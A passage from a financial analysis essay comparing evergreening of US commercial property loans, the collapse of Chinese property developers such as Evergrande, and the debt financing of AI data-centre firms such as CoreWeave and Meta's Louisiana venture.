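1. They compared banks lending in the same postcode. Weak banks that had extended many distressed loans made fewer new property loans.
2. They predicted new lending in each postcode twice, once with banks' actual shortfalls and once with every shortfall set to zero.

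The gap between the two predictions implies that evergreening reduced new commercial property lending by 4.8% to 5.3%. Ordinary business loans showed no meaningful overall effect, probably because companies could borrow from stronger banks.

Brown and colleagues object that demand for loans was falling anyway. Interest rates had risen by more than five percentage points in about 18 months, and cheaper buildings need smaller loans. Comparing banks in the same postcode deals with much of this objection, but some large banks may still have decided to lend less against property for other reasons.

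Extensions also add to the maturity wall, a large amount of debt falling due within a short period. At the end of 2023, property loans due within three years equalled 27% of the banks' capital after bond losses, up from 16% at the end of 2020. Loans due within five years equalled 40%, up from 24%. Losses on these loans would be much smaller than the amounts due. If a fifth of the loans due within three years defaulted and the banks lost 40% on each, they would lose about 2% of their capital.

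A maturity wall can also be a permanent feature of this kind of lending. Suppose a bank makes $10bn of new five-year loans every year and extends half of the loans that fall due each year by one year. The amount falling due is $10bn in the first year, $15bn in the second and $17.5bn in the third, and it eventually settles near $20bn. Each year, an observer would see an unusually large amount due in the coming year. If the bank extends 45% of the loans, the amount settles near $18bn, so even a normal rate of extensions produces a wall.

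Brown and colleagues similarly say that the wall visible at the start of 2023 shrank as borrowers repaid their loans or took out new ones.

### Evidence that banks became stricter

In *Pretend or Amend?* (2026), Glancy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used the same kind of supervisory data up to the end of 2025 and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Glancy began with a model in which a bank might extend a loan to hide a loss, to avoid the cost of seizing a building, or to give a sound borrower time to find a buyer or a new lender.

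The model uses the debt yield, which is a building's yearly income divided by its loan. An office building that earns 5 a year and owes 80 has a debt yield of 6.25%. If a building earns almost nothing, its owner has little reason to put in more money. A bank that wants to avoid a default must then offer easy terms and may add unpaid interest to the debt. If a bank expects repayment, it will ask the weakest borrowers to repay the most principal, because their loans are the riskiest to extend.

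In the model, a bank will extend even hopeless loans to hide losses if reporting a loss now costs it just an extra 1% of that loss. The borrowers then neglect their buildings because they expect to lose them, and nearly all of these loans eventually default. The model leaves out bank examiners, who could forbid such extensions.

Glancy tested four predictions by comparing 2023–2025 with the years before the pandemic.

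| If banks were hiding losses | What Glancy found |
|---|---|
| They would extend more loans | They extended about half of the debt falling due, up from about 45% |
| They would favour weak borrowers | Extensions for loans with debt yields below 8% fell by about 7 points relative to other loans |
| They would offer easier terms | Borrowers repaid an extra 2.5% of the balance, on average, to get an extension |
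| Fewer extended loans would pay off | 58% paid off within 18 months, down from 66%, but for comparable loans without an extension the share fell from 67% to 52% |

The increase in the first row came from large loans. Banks extended a smaller share of maturing loans by number than before. They had extended about 60% of maturing debt early in the pandemic, so the later rate was not unusual.

Banks were especially strict about extending loans when they had no claim on the owner's other assets. After 2022, when a building's income was very low, they extended about 20% of loans without such a claim, compared with about 40% of loans with one. About a fifth of the weakest borrowers who received extensions repaid at least 5% of their loan, up from less than a tenth before the pandemic.

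Large offices were a partial exception. Banks extended these loans slightly more often, although the increase was not statistically significant. But the share of extensions that required a repayment of at least 5% rose by about 13 percentage points more for large offices than for other buildings.

A repayment does not always mean that the owner expects to keep the building. Glancy notes that an owner with little hope of clearing the debt might still pay to keep collecting rent until the tenants' leases end. The evidence on later repayments partly reduces this concern. But eighteen months after an extension, about 31% of the debt had been neither paid off nor defaulted on, because the bank had extended it again. That share was about the same before the pandemic.

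### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies define a weak loan differently. Suppose one building's income has slipped from 10 to 9.5 on a debt of 60, while another has always earned 5 on a debt of 80. Crosignani and Prazad would count only the first as distressed, although its income is still almost 16% of its debt, while Glancy would count only the second as weak. Brown and colleagues criticize Crosignani and Prazad's definition for treating a small rise in running costs like a large loss of tenants.

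The definition of a weak bank matters even more. Glancy also compared banks with more and less capital, and found that both groups had become stricter. But he used the capital that banks report, whereas Crosignani and Prazad subtracted all the banks' losses on bonds. Glancy's stronger group could therefore include banks with large hidden losses on bonds. His comparison does not rule out evergreening by those banks, and his estimates are imprecise because the data cover so few banks.

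Brown and colleagues reject the adjustment for bond losses because they say bond prices normally change with interest rates. Yet Silicon Valley Bank, one of the 22 banks in Crosignani and Prazad's study, failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money after it sold bonds at a loss. Brown and colleagues also argue that evergreening could hardly matter, because overdue property loans were less than 0.1% of the banks' total assets. That figure comes from the banks' own reports, so it would be low if banks were hiding bad loans.

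Crosignani and Prazad mainly compared weak banks with strong ones in 2022 and 2023, while Glancy mainly compared all large banks with their own past behaviour over a longer period. A few weak banks could have been lenient with troubled borrowers while banks as a group became stricter. There is good evidence of some evergreening, especially from cases where different banks assessed the same property fund. But the effects are small, and Glancy's evidence on repayments makes it unlikely that large banks were hiding enough bad loans to cause a collapse.

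Neither study covers small banks, which hold more commercial property loans relative to their size. Glancy and Kurtzman (2025), in *Determinants of Pandemic-era CRE Distress*, used loans at large banks to estimate which kinds were likely to default, then applied the results to the kinds that small banks hold. They found that small banks had fewer overdue loans mainly because they had lent less against large offices, which explained about half of the two-percentage-point difference between large and small banks in 2023. The method cannot detect evergreening that is equally common at banks of all sizes, because it takes the large banks' reported defaults as given.

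Glancy and Kurtzman also compared bank loans with property loans that investors hold through mortgage bonds. The firms that manage the loans in these bonds have a legal duty to recover as much as possible, so they have much less freedom than banks to delay a loss. Office loans in the bonds defaulted more often than office loans at large banks, but differences in building size, the amount borrowed and the lender's claim on other assets explained the whole gap. About 16.5% of all property loans at large banks that fell due in 2023 defaulted, four percentage points more than among loans in mortgage bonds. Banks that were hiding most of their bad loans would be unlikely to report a higher default rate.

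### The wave of bank failures that has not come

In May 2024 Howard Lutnick, then chairman of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, predicted that between 500 and 1,000 American banks would fail. He also said that a regional bank would fail "every single weekend" in 2025 and 2026. The two predictions are inconsistent, because one failure every weekend for two years makes only 104.

The Real Deal's 2026 article on Glancy's paper, *“Extend and pretend” is not real, Fed economist says*, counted one bank failure since the forecast, that of a tiny Oklahoma bank whose chief executive had apparently committed fraud. Pulaski Savings Bank in Chicago and Santa Anna National Bank in Texas also failed in 2025, so the count was too low, but three failures are still far from a wave.

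Many borrowers got into trouble. Before the pandemic, property owners repaid about half of their debt at large banks when it fell due. In 2023 they repaid about a third, and the share for office loans fell from more than 40% to about 20%. Most of the decline came from missed payments, which the banks reported. Repayments began to recover for loans due in late 2024 and 2025, although defaults at maturity were still above their pre-pandemic level at the end of 2025.

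More than half of the extended loans were paid off within 18 months, so for most of them the collapse that forecasters expected appears to have been avoided. In Japan, by contrast, weak firms kept receiving new credit and still performed poorly. The outcome is less certain for American offices, especially for loans that banks have extended more than once.

An extension can solve the problem if the owner pays down the debt. Suppose the owner of the office building that earns 5 a year owes 80 and repays 5% of the remaining debt at each yearly extension. After five extensions the debt is about 62 and the debt yield is just above 8%, even though the building still earns 5 a year.

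## Chinese property developers, 2009 to 2024: buyers' deposits and government policy

Banks financed only part of China's property boom. Developers also spent buyers' payments for flats they had not yet built. The government repeatedly made it easier to buy homes when the market weakened. The boom lasted more than a decade after its best-known critic began warning about it.

Jim Chanos, the short seller who had bet against Enron, started studying Chinese property in late 2009. Accounts of his forecast differ. In January 2010 he told CNBC, "We are not calling for an impending crash", though he called the property bubble unprecedented (Oprita, 2010). The New York Times, quoted on a World Bank blog, reported that he thought the economy was headed for a crash. A columnist in Today's Machining World, an American trade magazine, wrote that Chanos expected the bubble to burst later in 2010 or in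 2011, but this paraphrase is weak evidence that he ever gave a date.

Jim Chanos argued that ordinary people could not afford the flats. Sinocism's *Is Jim Chanos Right About A China Real Estate Bubble?* quotes him comparing a $150,000 flat with a couple's income of $7,000 or $8,000 a year, which makes the price about 20 times their income. It objects that prices varied widely between cities. Incomes also grew faster than prices. According to official figures, average urban income rose to about 2.5 times its 2009 level by 2020, while the average price of a new home roughly doubled. At those rates, the flat would have cost about 16 times the couple's income by 2020, which is slightly more affordable but still very expensive.

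He also thought the government could hasten or delay the market's fall but not prevent it. In November 2010 he told Fortune, in an article carried by Fortune China (2010), that the market might turn sooner than most people expected if officials clamped down on speculators. Otherwise, he said, it would only climb "a few more rungs on the diving board" first.

Evergrande defaulted in December 2021 and Sunac in May 2022. If a collapse means that two of the ten largest developers default within a year, it came about twelve years after Chanos began his research.

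### Flats paid for before they were built

In a 2021 interview with Parramore, Chanos explained that an American who buys a flat in a new development typically pays 10% at first and the rest on completion. A Chinese buyer paid up front, usually with a mortgage, in effect giving the developer an interest-free loan that the buyer could not normally get back while building continued. Lenders to the bank conduits of 2007 could withdraw their money within a month, whereas the danger for Chinese developers was that new buyers would stop coming.

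Evergrande owed 2,437bn yuan, or about $340bn, at the end of 2022, according to accounts it published in July 2023. Of this, 721bn was money that buyers had paid for flats they had not received. The company owed another 1,002bn to suppliers and other trade creditors, many of whom had waited a long time to be paid. It owed only a quarter of the total, 612bn, to banks, bondholders and other lenders.

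Suppose a developer's buyers pay in full when they sign, and the developer spends 60% of the price on construction the following year. Each year it spends whatever cash is left on land, interest and overheads. The table shows what happens if sales grow by 20% a year and then either keep growing or halve.

| Billions of yuan | Sales | Cost of building last year's flats | Left for land, interest and overheads |
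|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Year 2 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Year 3 | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| Year 4, if growth continues | 173 | 86 | 86 |
| Year 4, if sales halve | 72 | 86 | 14 short |

If sales halve, the developer cannot finish the flats it sold in year 3, even if it buys no land and pays no interest. With interest and overheads of 30bn a year, a 20% fall in sales is enough to leave it short of cash. This can happen even if the developer has not lost money on any flat, because it has spent its buyers' money on land, which is hard to sell when few people want flats.

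Paying suppliers late gains the developer some time. If sales halve and interest and overheads cost 30bn, it must leave 44bn of bills unpaid in year 4. If sales then stay at 72bn, building costs and overheads take 73bn in year 5, so the developer still cannot pay the old bills. Suppliers stop work, people who see the unfinished towers have good reason to buy elsewhere, and sales fall further.

### Citron's report on Evergrande

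On 21 June 2012, Citron Research, the trading name of the American short seller Andrew Left, published a 57-page attack on Evergrande. The developer had reported equity of 35bn yuan, but Citron put the true figure at minus 36bn. Citron also alleged bribery, hidden debts and financing schemes that relied on "perpetually growing pre-sales".

Citron wrote that "the only uncertainty is the timing" of Evergrande's end, but it also suggested that the end was near. According to the South China Morning Post's *Evergrande reports fraud claim to police* (2012), Citron expected Evergrande to be severely short of cash that year. Evergrande survived that year and another nine.

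The shares closed 11% lower that day. Deutsche Bank, UBS and J.P. Morgan published rebuttals of Citron's claims. Left had sold 4.1 million shares short since 6 June and began buying them back on the day the report came out. His profit of HK$1.6m (about $200,000) therefore did not depend on Evergrande failing.

Hong Kong's Market Misconduct Tribunal ruled in August 2016 that Citron's claims of insolvency and fraudulent accounting were false or misleading. It found that Left had been reckless or at least negligent. He had worked from a draft that arrived anonymously in the post and had not asked Evergrande for an explanation, and there was no evidence that he had consulted an expert on Hong Kong's accounting rules. Some of his errors were basic. Citron's accusation that Evergrande had inflated its assets by 4bn yuan relied on a calculation that allowed 10 square metres for each parking space.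 An accounting expert told the tribunal that nobody could open a car door in a space that small, and Evergrande said the right figure was 25 to 30 square metres.

In October 2016 the tribunal banned Left from trading in Hong Kong for five years, the maximum, and ordered him to give up his profit and pay costs, according to the Securities and Futures Commission's *Market Misconduct Tribunal bans Andrew Left of Citron Research from trading securities* (2016). Asia Law Network reports that he lost an appeal in February 2019.

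The ruling is weak evidence that Evergrande was solvent in 2012. Left had asked for the company's internal records, but the tribunal refused because it was judging his claims against what was public when he made them. It relied partly on the PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) partner who had audited Evergrande and seen no sign of fraud. In Webb-site's *Andrew Left and the right to be wrong* (2016), the Hong Kong campaigner David Webb argued that insolvency is a matter of opinion until liquidators find out what the assets are worth. He also accused the tribunal of confusing solvency with having enough cash to pay the next bills.

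### From easing to the three red lines

China's central bank cut interest rates in the month of Citron's report and again in July 2012. The next serious slump came in 2014. By March 2015 the developer Kaisa had defaulted on foreign debts, and the South China Morning Post reported a glut of housing in the smaller cities where Evergrande was strong. Sales recovered strongly after the government cut interest rates again, lowered the minimum deposit for buyers and paid many people in cash for homes it demolished.

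GMT Research (2017), a Hong Kong firm that looks for misleading accounts, was not persuaded by the recovery. In January 2017 it calculated that nearly a fifth of the development properties Evergrande had ever completed were still unsold. It thought Evergrande should write down these properties by 21bn yuan and its land by 25bn, enough to wipe out roughly all its equity. By October, Evergrande's shares had risen about sixfold.

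Chanos told Parramore that the government had tried four times since 2009 to slow the property market. The first three times, economic growth soon faltered and officials reversed course. Bankers and buyers concluded from each reversal that they could not lose money on flats.

The fourth attempt began on 20 August 2020, when regulators announced the "three red lines". UBS's *China‘s three red lines* gives the tests that developers had to meet:

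- Liabilities of less than 70% of assets, leaving out buyers' advance payments.
- Debt, minus cash, of less than 100% of equity.
- More cash than short-term debt.

A developer that passed all three tests could increase its debt by up to 15% a year. Each failure lowered the limit by five percentage points, so a developer that failed all three, as Evergrande did, could not add any debt.

The rules left developers free to owe more to buyers and suppliers. Suppose a developer has assets of 100 and liabilities of 85, of which 30 are advance payments. Excluding the advances, its liabilities are 55 and its assets 70, a ratio of 79%. If it collects another 20 from buyers and uses the money to repay loans, the ratio falls to 35/50, or 70%, although the developer still owes 85. Evergrande's borrowings fell from 717bn yuan to 572bn in the first half of 2021, while its debts to suppliers and other trade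 creditors rose from 829bn to 951bn.

In December 2021 Evergrande failed to pay interest on its dollar bonds before the grace period ended. A Hong Kong court ordered it into liquidation on 29 January 2024.

### Did the red lines cause the collapse?

The timing suggests that they did. Chen, Du and Ma (2024), in *Spillover Effects of RE Sector*, describe the policy as unexpected and the first to limit developers' liabilities. *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (2026) reports that the announcement hit developers' shares across the whole sector. Evergrande's first troubles, by contrast, spread mainly to developers concentrated in less developed regions.

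Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on companies outside property. They counted a company as more exposed if its shares had moved closely with those of developers that broke more of the red lines. More exposed companies then faced higher financing costs and cut back their business more, partly because companies in the same supply chain give one another credit. This is good evidence that the policy did economic damage but does not show how many developers would have defaulted without it. Regulators also capped banks' property lending from January 2021, which makes the effects of the two policies hard to separate.

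The red lines probably explain the collapse's timing, in 2021, better than its severity. Developers with plenty of cash and few unfinished flats could have coped with slower borrowing, but Evergrande needed new money to finish flats it had already sold.

The government could not restart the boom as it had before. Bloomberg's *What China's Three Red Lines Mean for Property Firms* describes how regulators adjusted the rules as developers ran short of cash. More support followed, but buyers had seen flats go unfinished, and in 2022 some stopped paying their mortgages in protest. The floor area of new homes and other new buildings sold fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024.

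### How much the early bears got right

Evergrande's share price shows how little an early warning was worth to an investor who acted on it and waited.

| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Evergrande lists as Chanos begins his research | HK$3.50 (offer price) |
| 20 June 2012 | Last close before Citron's report | HK$4.48 |
| January 2017 | GMT publishes its estimates | About HK$5 |
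| October 2017 | Peak | About HK$30 |
| December 2021 | Default | About HK$1.80 |
| 29 January 2024 | Liquidation order | HK$0.16 |

A fund that shorted Evergrande at HK$4.48, in an amount equal to 5% of its assets, would have been down by about 28% of those assets when the share price peaked. If its clients and broker had let it hold the position until the liquidation, it would have gained less than 5% of its original assets in almost twelve years, before borrowing fees and the dividends a short seller must pay to the shares' owner.

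Chanos was largely right about the cause. He pointed to debt-funded overbuilding across the whole country, and the defaults spread to dozens of developers, including Country Garden, once the largest by sales. He also expected a government clampdown to hasten the collapse, and it did. But he expected a collapse whatever the government did and set no limit on how long it might take, so no number of good years could have proved him wrong.

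Citron's record is more mixed. It correctly saw that Evergrande depended on growing sales of unbuilt flats. It was wrong about the cash shortage in 2012, and it insisted that Evergrande was "not a story about the 'China real estate bubble'", although the company eventually fell with the rest of the sector. Citron also claimed that some of Evergrande's business partners were really lenders with a right to their money back, but the tribunal accepted expert evidence that these arrangements were ordinary loans already in the accounts. In 2017, however, Evergrande did something close to what Citron had described when it raised 130bn yuan by selling shares in its main subsidiary and promised to buy them back if the subsidiary failed to list by a deadline.

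Left has asked for an apology and a refund. Fortune (2024) reported his demand after China's securities regulator accused Evergrande of inflating its revenue by 564bn yuan over 2019 and 2020, mostly by counting flats as sold too early. This also made the company look less indebted, because a buyer's advance payment stops being a liability once the developer records the sale. In September 2024 Chinese authorities fined PwC's mainland firm 441m yuan over its Evergrande audits. These findings make the auditor's assurances to the tribunal less persuasive, but they concern accounts from at least seven years after those Citron attacked, and nobody has shown that Evergrande was insolvent in 2012.

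### The sector in 2026

House prices are still falling in most Chinese cities, though more slowly. In October 2026 new homes cost 0.1% less than a year earlier in the four largest cities and 3.6% less in the smallest of the 70 cities surveyed, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026). The stock of unsold new homes had shrunk for eight months in a row. Property investment in the first nine months of the year was 20.6% lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities report narrowed home price declines in September* (2026). Money Digest's *The Truth Behind China's Over $100 Billion Real Estate Collapse* reports that the government repealed the three red lines in January.

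The government is still delaying defaults. China Vanke, a large developer whose main shareholder is state-owned, lost a record 88.6bn yuan in 2025 and owed 351bn yuan in June 2026. According to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *PROPERTY REVIEW* (2026), regulators have asked some banks to extend Vanke's overdue loans and not to class them as bad, which amounts to evergreening.

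Bondholders have also let Vanke delay repayment. It now wants to postpone most of a 1.2bn yuan repayment that it had already postponed earlier in the year, and is offering to pay 5% of the principal on 15 December, according to Yicai Global's *China Vanke Seeks to Extend Onshore Bond for Second Time* (2026). Bondholders will meet on 8 December to vote on the proposal. Caixin's *境内债谋求二次展期 万科能否再度顺利“闯关”？* (2026) reports that Vanke had 52bn yuan in cash at the end of September, 6.6bn less than three months earlier. Wang's *China’s Wealth Products Face Redemption Pressure as Developer Debt Fears Mount* (2026) reports that the troubles of Vanke and Zhuhai Huafa, a state-owned conglomerate, have led savers to withdraw money from investment products and made borrowing harder for weaker companies.

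## AI data-centre debt in 2025 and 2026

Like the Chinese developers, companies that build AI data centres often spend customers' money before delivering what it paid for. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, does this on a large scale and also borrows heavily. Since late 2025, lenders have changed their minds about the company more than once.

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and later rented out the Nvidia chips it had collected. Its customers now include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. At the end of September 2026 it owed $46.9bn. The main rating agencies class the company as junk, which means they see a substantial risk of default.

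### How the price of credit changed

| Date | Borrowing | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Applied Digital's bonds for a data centre let to CoreWeave | About 10% |
| March 2026 | $8.5bn loan to a CoreWeave vehicle | 2.25 points over the benchmark rate |
| April 2026 | $2.75bn of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 9.75% |
| June 2026 | Applied Digital's bonds for the same data centre | 7% |
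| June 2026 | More of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 9.675% |
| December 2026 | $4.35bn loan to another CoreWeave vehicle | 3 points over the benchmark rate |

In November 2025 CoreWeave reported a delay at a data centre and cut its planned investment for the year from at least $20bn to at most $14bn (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026 lenders were much keener to lend. Applied Digital, which owns the data centre in North Dakota and depends on CoreWeave's rent, could issue bonds at a lower interest rate. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) wrongly treats this as a fall in CoreWeave's own costs. CoreWeave could also borrow easily, and its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) lists more than $10bn of new unsecured debt and convertible bonds.

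In October, CoreWeave's June bonds fell until they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A buyer at that price would earn about 15% a year if the company paid everything it owed. A credit default swap, which insures against default, cost nearly $11 a year for each $100 of CoreWeave's debt. If creditors would recover $40 of each $100 after a default, the swap's seller would break even when the chance of default was about 18% a year. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% that month, as trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) reported.

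Interest rates were part of the reason. In *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, Ma (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was raising rates again and that bond yields were at their highest level in more than 20 years. Investors were also asking whether spending on AI would pay off.

CoreWeave published strong results on 10 November, but its unsecured bonds due in 2031 still yielded 17.9% two weeks later. In the first days of December, investors placed more than $10bn of orders for the new vehicle's $4.35bn loan, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 rose the same week from a low of 71.75 cents on the dollar to 79.25. So CoreWeave could again borrow through a vehicle, at a higher margin than in March, but still could not borrow unsecured at a rate it was willing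 to pay.

### Why lenders trust the vehicle more than the company

The December loan has an investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give to debt they think unlikely to default. CoreWeave's executives regard such loans as a way to keep borrowing when markets are nervous. The arrangement works roughly like this:

1. CoreWeave agrees to supply Meta with computing for several years. Meta must pay for the capacity that CoreWeave makes available, even if Meta does not use it.
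2. A separate vehicle buys the chips for the contract and receives Meta's payments.
3. The lenders' money waits in an escrow account, and the vehicle draws on it to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia.
4. Meta's payments go into the vehicle's own account, which pays the lenders first. CoreWeave receives what is left.
5. The lenders get their principal back in instalments over six years. They do not have to rely on a refinancing at the end.
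6. If CoreWeave breaks the customer contract or goes bankrupt, a "cash trap" stops the vehicle from passing money up to it.

The published terms of the March loan include the cash trap. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter based on CoreWeave's filings, examined the December loan in late November, before the company had filed the loan's terms. Meta had just sold five-year bonds at 5.85%, and bankers expected the vehicle to pay 7% to 7.5%. That expected rate was close to Meta's and more than ten points below the yield on CoreWeave's own bonds.

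The loan is still riskier than lending to Meta. Under the contract CoreWeave has filed, Meta pays only for services it receives, so the lenders depend on CoreWeave to get the data centre running and keep it running. Meta may have promised more for this loan, but nobody had published such a promise.

金融界 also reports that the arrangement keeps the debt off CoreWeave's balance sheet. That is doubtful, because the company's reported debt includes its earlier vehicle loans, including March's. CoreWeave's vehicles mainly change who gets paid first, whereas Enron used its vehicles to hide what it owed.

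### What unsecured creditors are left with

Suppose a vehicle earns $1,400m a year from its customer after running costs and owes its lenders $950m a year in interest and principal. The company that set it up has $3bn of unsecured bonds at 10% and no other income.

| Millions of dollars a year | Customer pays in full | Customer pays 20% less | Cash trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's income | 1,400 | 1,120 | 1,400 |
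| Paid to the vehicle's lenders | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Passed to the company | 450 | 170 | 0 |
| Interest on the company's bonds | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Left over | 150 | 130 short | 300 short |

A 20% fall in income costs the vehicle's lenders nothing, but the company can no longer pay its bondholders. An actual loan can be stricter than this example. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that if a customer of one of CoreWeave's older vehicles renegotiates its contract downwards, the repayments stay the same unless the lenders agree to reduce them.

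CoreWeave also guarantees most of the vehicles' loans, though not the one from March. If a guaranteed vehicle runs out of money, its lenders can claim the unpaid balance from CoreWeave and compete with the bondholders for the company's assets. In *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, Global Data Center Hub (2026) calculated from the third-quarter accounts that lenders and suppliers can pursue CoreWeave itself for $41.6bn of the $46.9bn of debt.

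Those accounts also show where new borrowing landed between June and September.

| Billions of dollars | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three older vehicle loans | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Four newer vehicle loans | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| Supplier credit owed by CoreWeave | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Convertible bonds due in 2033 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Bank credit line | 0 | 1.2 |

The older vehicles were paying down their loans as planned, but CoreWeave itself took on $8.1bn of debt in three months, more than all the vehicles combined. In that time, the principal it must repay in 2027 rose from $6.2bn to $11.0bn. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of that $11.0bn, or $4.7bn to $6.8bn, falls outside the vehicles' loans.

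CoreWeave's interest expense was $846m in the third quarter, while its operating income was $207m. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports a net loss of $709m, up from $110m a year earlier. The company expects interest expense of $1.05bn to $1.15bn in the fourth quarter.

Two of CoreWeave's older loans require repayments large enough to keep expected income from customers at 1.4 times the remaining interest and principal, or larger repayments if the chips lose too much value. The vehicles that took out those loans are close to being hedge borrowers in Minsky's sense. CoreWeave as a whole looks more like a Ponzi borrower, because its operating income does not cover its interest, though that label may be too harsh for a company growing this fast. CoreWeave pays for chips and buildings months before they earn anything, and its operating income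 is measured after deducting a large charge for depreciation of its chips. If it stopped expanding, its income might catch up with its interest, but the repayments in 2027 would still be due.

### Money from customers and suppliers

On the November call, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company did not intend to issue unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. He projected less than $5bn of new debt of any kind at the parent company over that time. CoreWeave hopes to fill most of its funding gap with loans to its financing vehicles, customers' prepayments and supplier credit.

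Customers have paid something in advance on 70% of CoreWeave's deals this year. The company pays no interest on that money, though any discount it gives in return would amount to interest. In the third quarter these advances brought in $2.1bn, slightly more than CoreWeave's total cash flow from operations. Over the same three months, the amount customers owed for past work rose by $1.7bn, which reduced cash flow. Without either effect, operations would still have brought in cash, but far less than the $9.4bn the company spent on equipment.

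CoreWeave expects another $9bn of prepayments and deposits by about February 2027, including more than $3bn related to data centres already in operation. Prepayments bring in cash sooner but leave less to collect later. If a customer that normally pays $100m a month pays a year in advance, CoreWeave has $1.2bn today but receives no cash from that customer for the next twelve months, while still having to pay for electricity, rent and staff.

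Prepayments also come with conditions. If an event outside CoreWeave's control delays delivery by 30 days, OpenAI can cancel the order and recover whatever it has paid for services not yet received. Meta has a similar right, but CoreWeave has blacked out the length of the required delay in the published contract. By the time a customer cancels, CoreWeave may have spent much of the money on the data centre. These customers have good lawyers and a contractual right to a refund, whereas Chinese flat buyers had little hope of one while building continued. In the third quarter CoreWeave reclassified $1.9bn of prepayments because the underlying contracts had become cancellable.

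CoreWeave's suppliers let it take equipment now and pay later, and this credit grew by $2.7bn in the quarter. If CoreWeave does not pay, suppliers can claim against the company itself. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, also helped fund CoreWeave this year by buying $2bn of its new shares.

How much CoreWeave needs from these sources depends heavily on what share of its investment lenders will finance. Analysts expect it to invest about $46bn in 2027. It would have to find $4.6bn elsewhere if vehicle loans covered 90% of that, and $13.8bn if they covered 70%. Both shares are realistic, since the December loan was to finance more than 90% of the equipment backing it and the August 2026 loan covers at most 70%.

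### Loans and leases that outlast the contracts

The $2.6bn August loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts backing it last about three on average, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If the vehicle repaid the principal evenly over five years, it would still owe about $1bn when those contracts ended. It would then have to rent out three-year-old chips at whatever price it could get.

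CoreWeave accepts this risk because short contracts earn it more than $40m a year per megawatt of computing capacity, compared with $20m to $25m for contracts lasting four or five years. Old chips have so far gained value, although many sceptics expect them to lose it quickly as better ones arrive. CoreWeave's managers said that two older generations of Nvidia chips rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second. They gave no detailed price list, and a shortage that raises rents can end once enough new data centres open.

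The leases on CoreWeave's buildings last even longer, typically 12 to 15 years. If the company loses a customer in year four, it still has at least eight years of rent to pay. Its position resembles that of American office owners after 2022, except that CoreWeave is committed to paying rent for longer than its customers are committed to paying CoreWeave.

### The large technology companies and Meta's guarantee

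CoreWeave is small compared with the companies that supply most of the money for AI data centres. In November, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300bn of bonds in 2026. According to EconoTimes, The Economist counted nearly $850bn of borrowing by mid-October across the whole AI supply chain, including electricity companies.

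These companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. J.P. Morgan Asset Management says the cash their businesses generate no longer covers their infrastructure spending. It estimates that the full build-out could cost about $5 trillion by 2030, with investment-grade lenders supplying about $2 trillion of that. A company like Meta can still borrow because it earns large profits from advertising, so lenders can expect repayment whether or not they believe in AI.

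Meta has also kept one of its largest projects off its balance sheet. In October 2025 it formed a venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to build a data-centre campus in Louisiana for about $27bn. Meta owns 20% of the venture and the funds own the rest. The venture borrows, builds the campus and rents it to Meta from 2029. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, though it can renew.

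Lenders would not normally finance such an expensive and specialised building backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta gave a residual-value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. The threshold starts at about $28bn and declines over time. If Meta left while the threshold was still $28bn and the campus was worth $18bn, Meta would owe $10bn.

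Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $46.0bn at the end of June 2026. That includes $12.3bn of rent and the full $28bn threshold. The remaining $5.7bn or so covers its investment and the funding it has promised. It would lose the whole amount only if the campus became worthless.

Meta treats the venture as independent because it concluded that it lacks the power to direct the venture. Its auditor listed this conclusion as a critical audit matter, meaning the judgement was especially difficult. By contrast, SpaceX reports $12.9bn of debt for chips that it sold to an investment firm and leased back, because the accounting rules did not let it treat the deal as a sale.

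The guarantee resembles those that banks gave their conduits in 2007, because in both cases outside lenders rely on a sponsor whose accounts do not show the full debt. But lenders to the Louisiana venture hold long-term bonds and cannot demand repayment at short notice. Meta also publishes its maximum loss, which few banks did for their conduits.

### Two readings of the same figures

The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of late 2026 calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". CoreWeave's filings support each part of that description. The company has seven vehicle loans with different repayment rules. It buys chips from Nvidia, which is also one of its biggest shareholders. It also removes the detailed repayment schedules from its published loan agreements, so outsiders know when repayments start but not their exact size. The Bank warned that such links make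 trouble in one area more likely to spread.

The research firm Gartner doubts that AI data centres will earn enough to cover their costs. Ma cites its estimate that their owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to pay for investment and financing and earn a 12% return.

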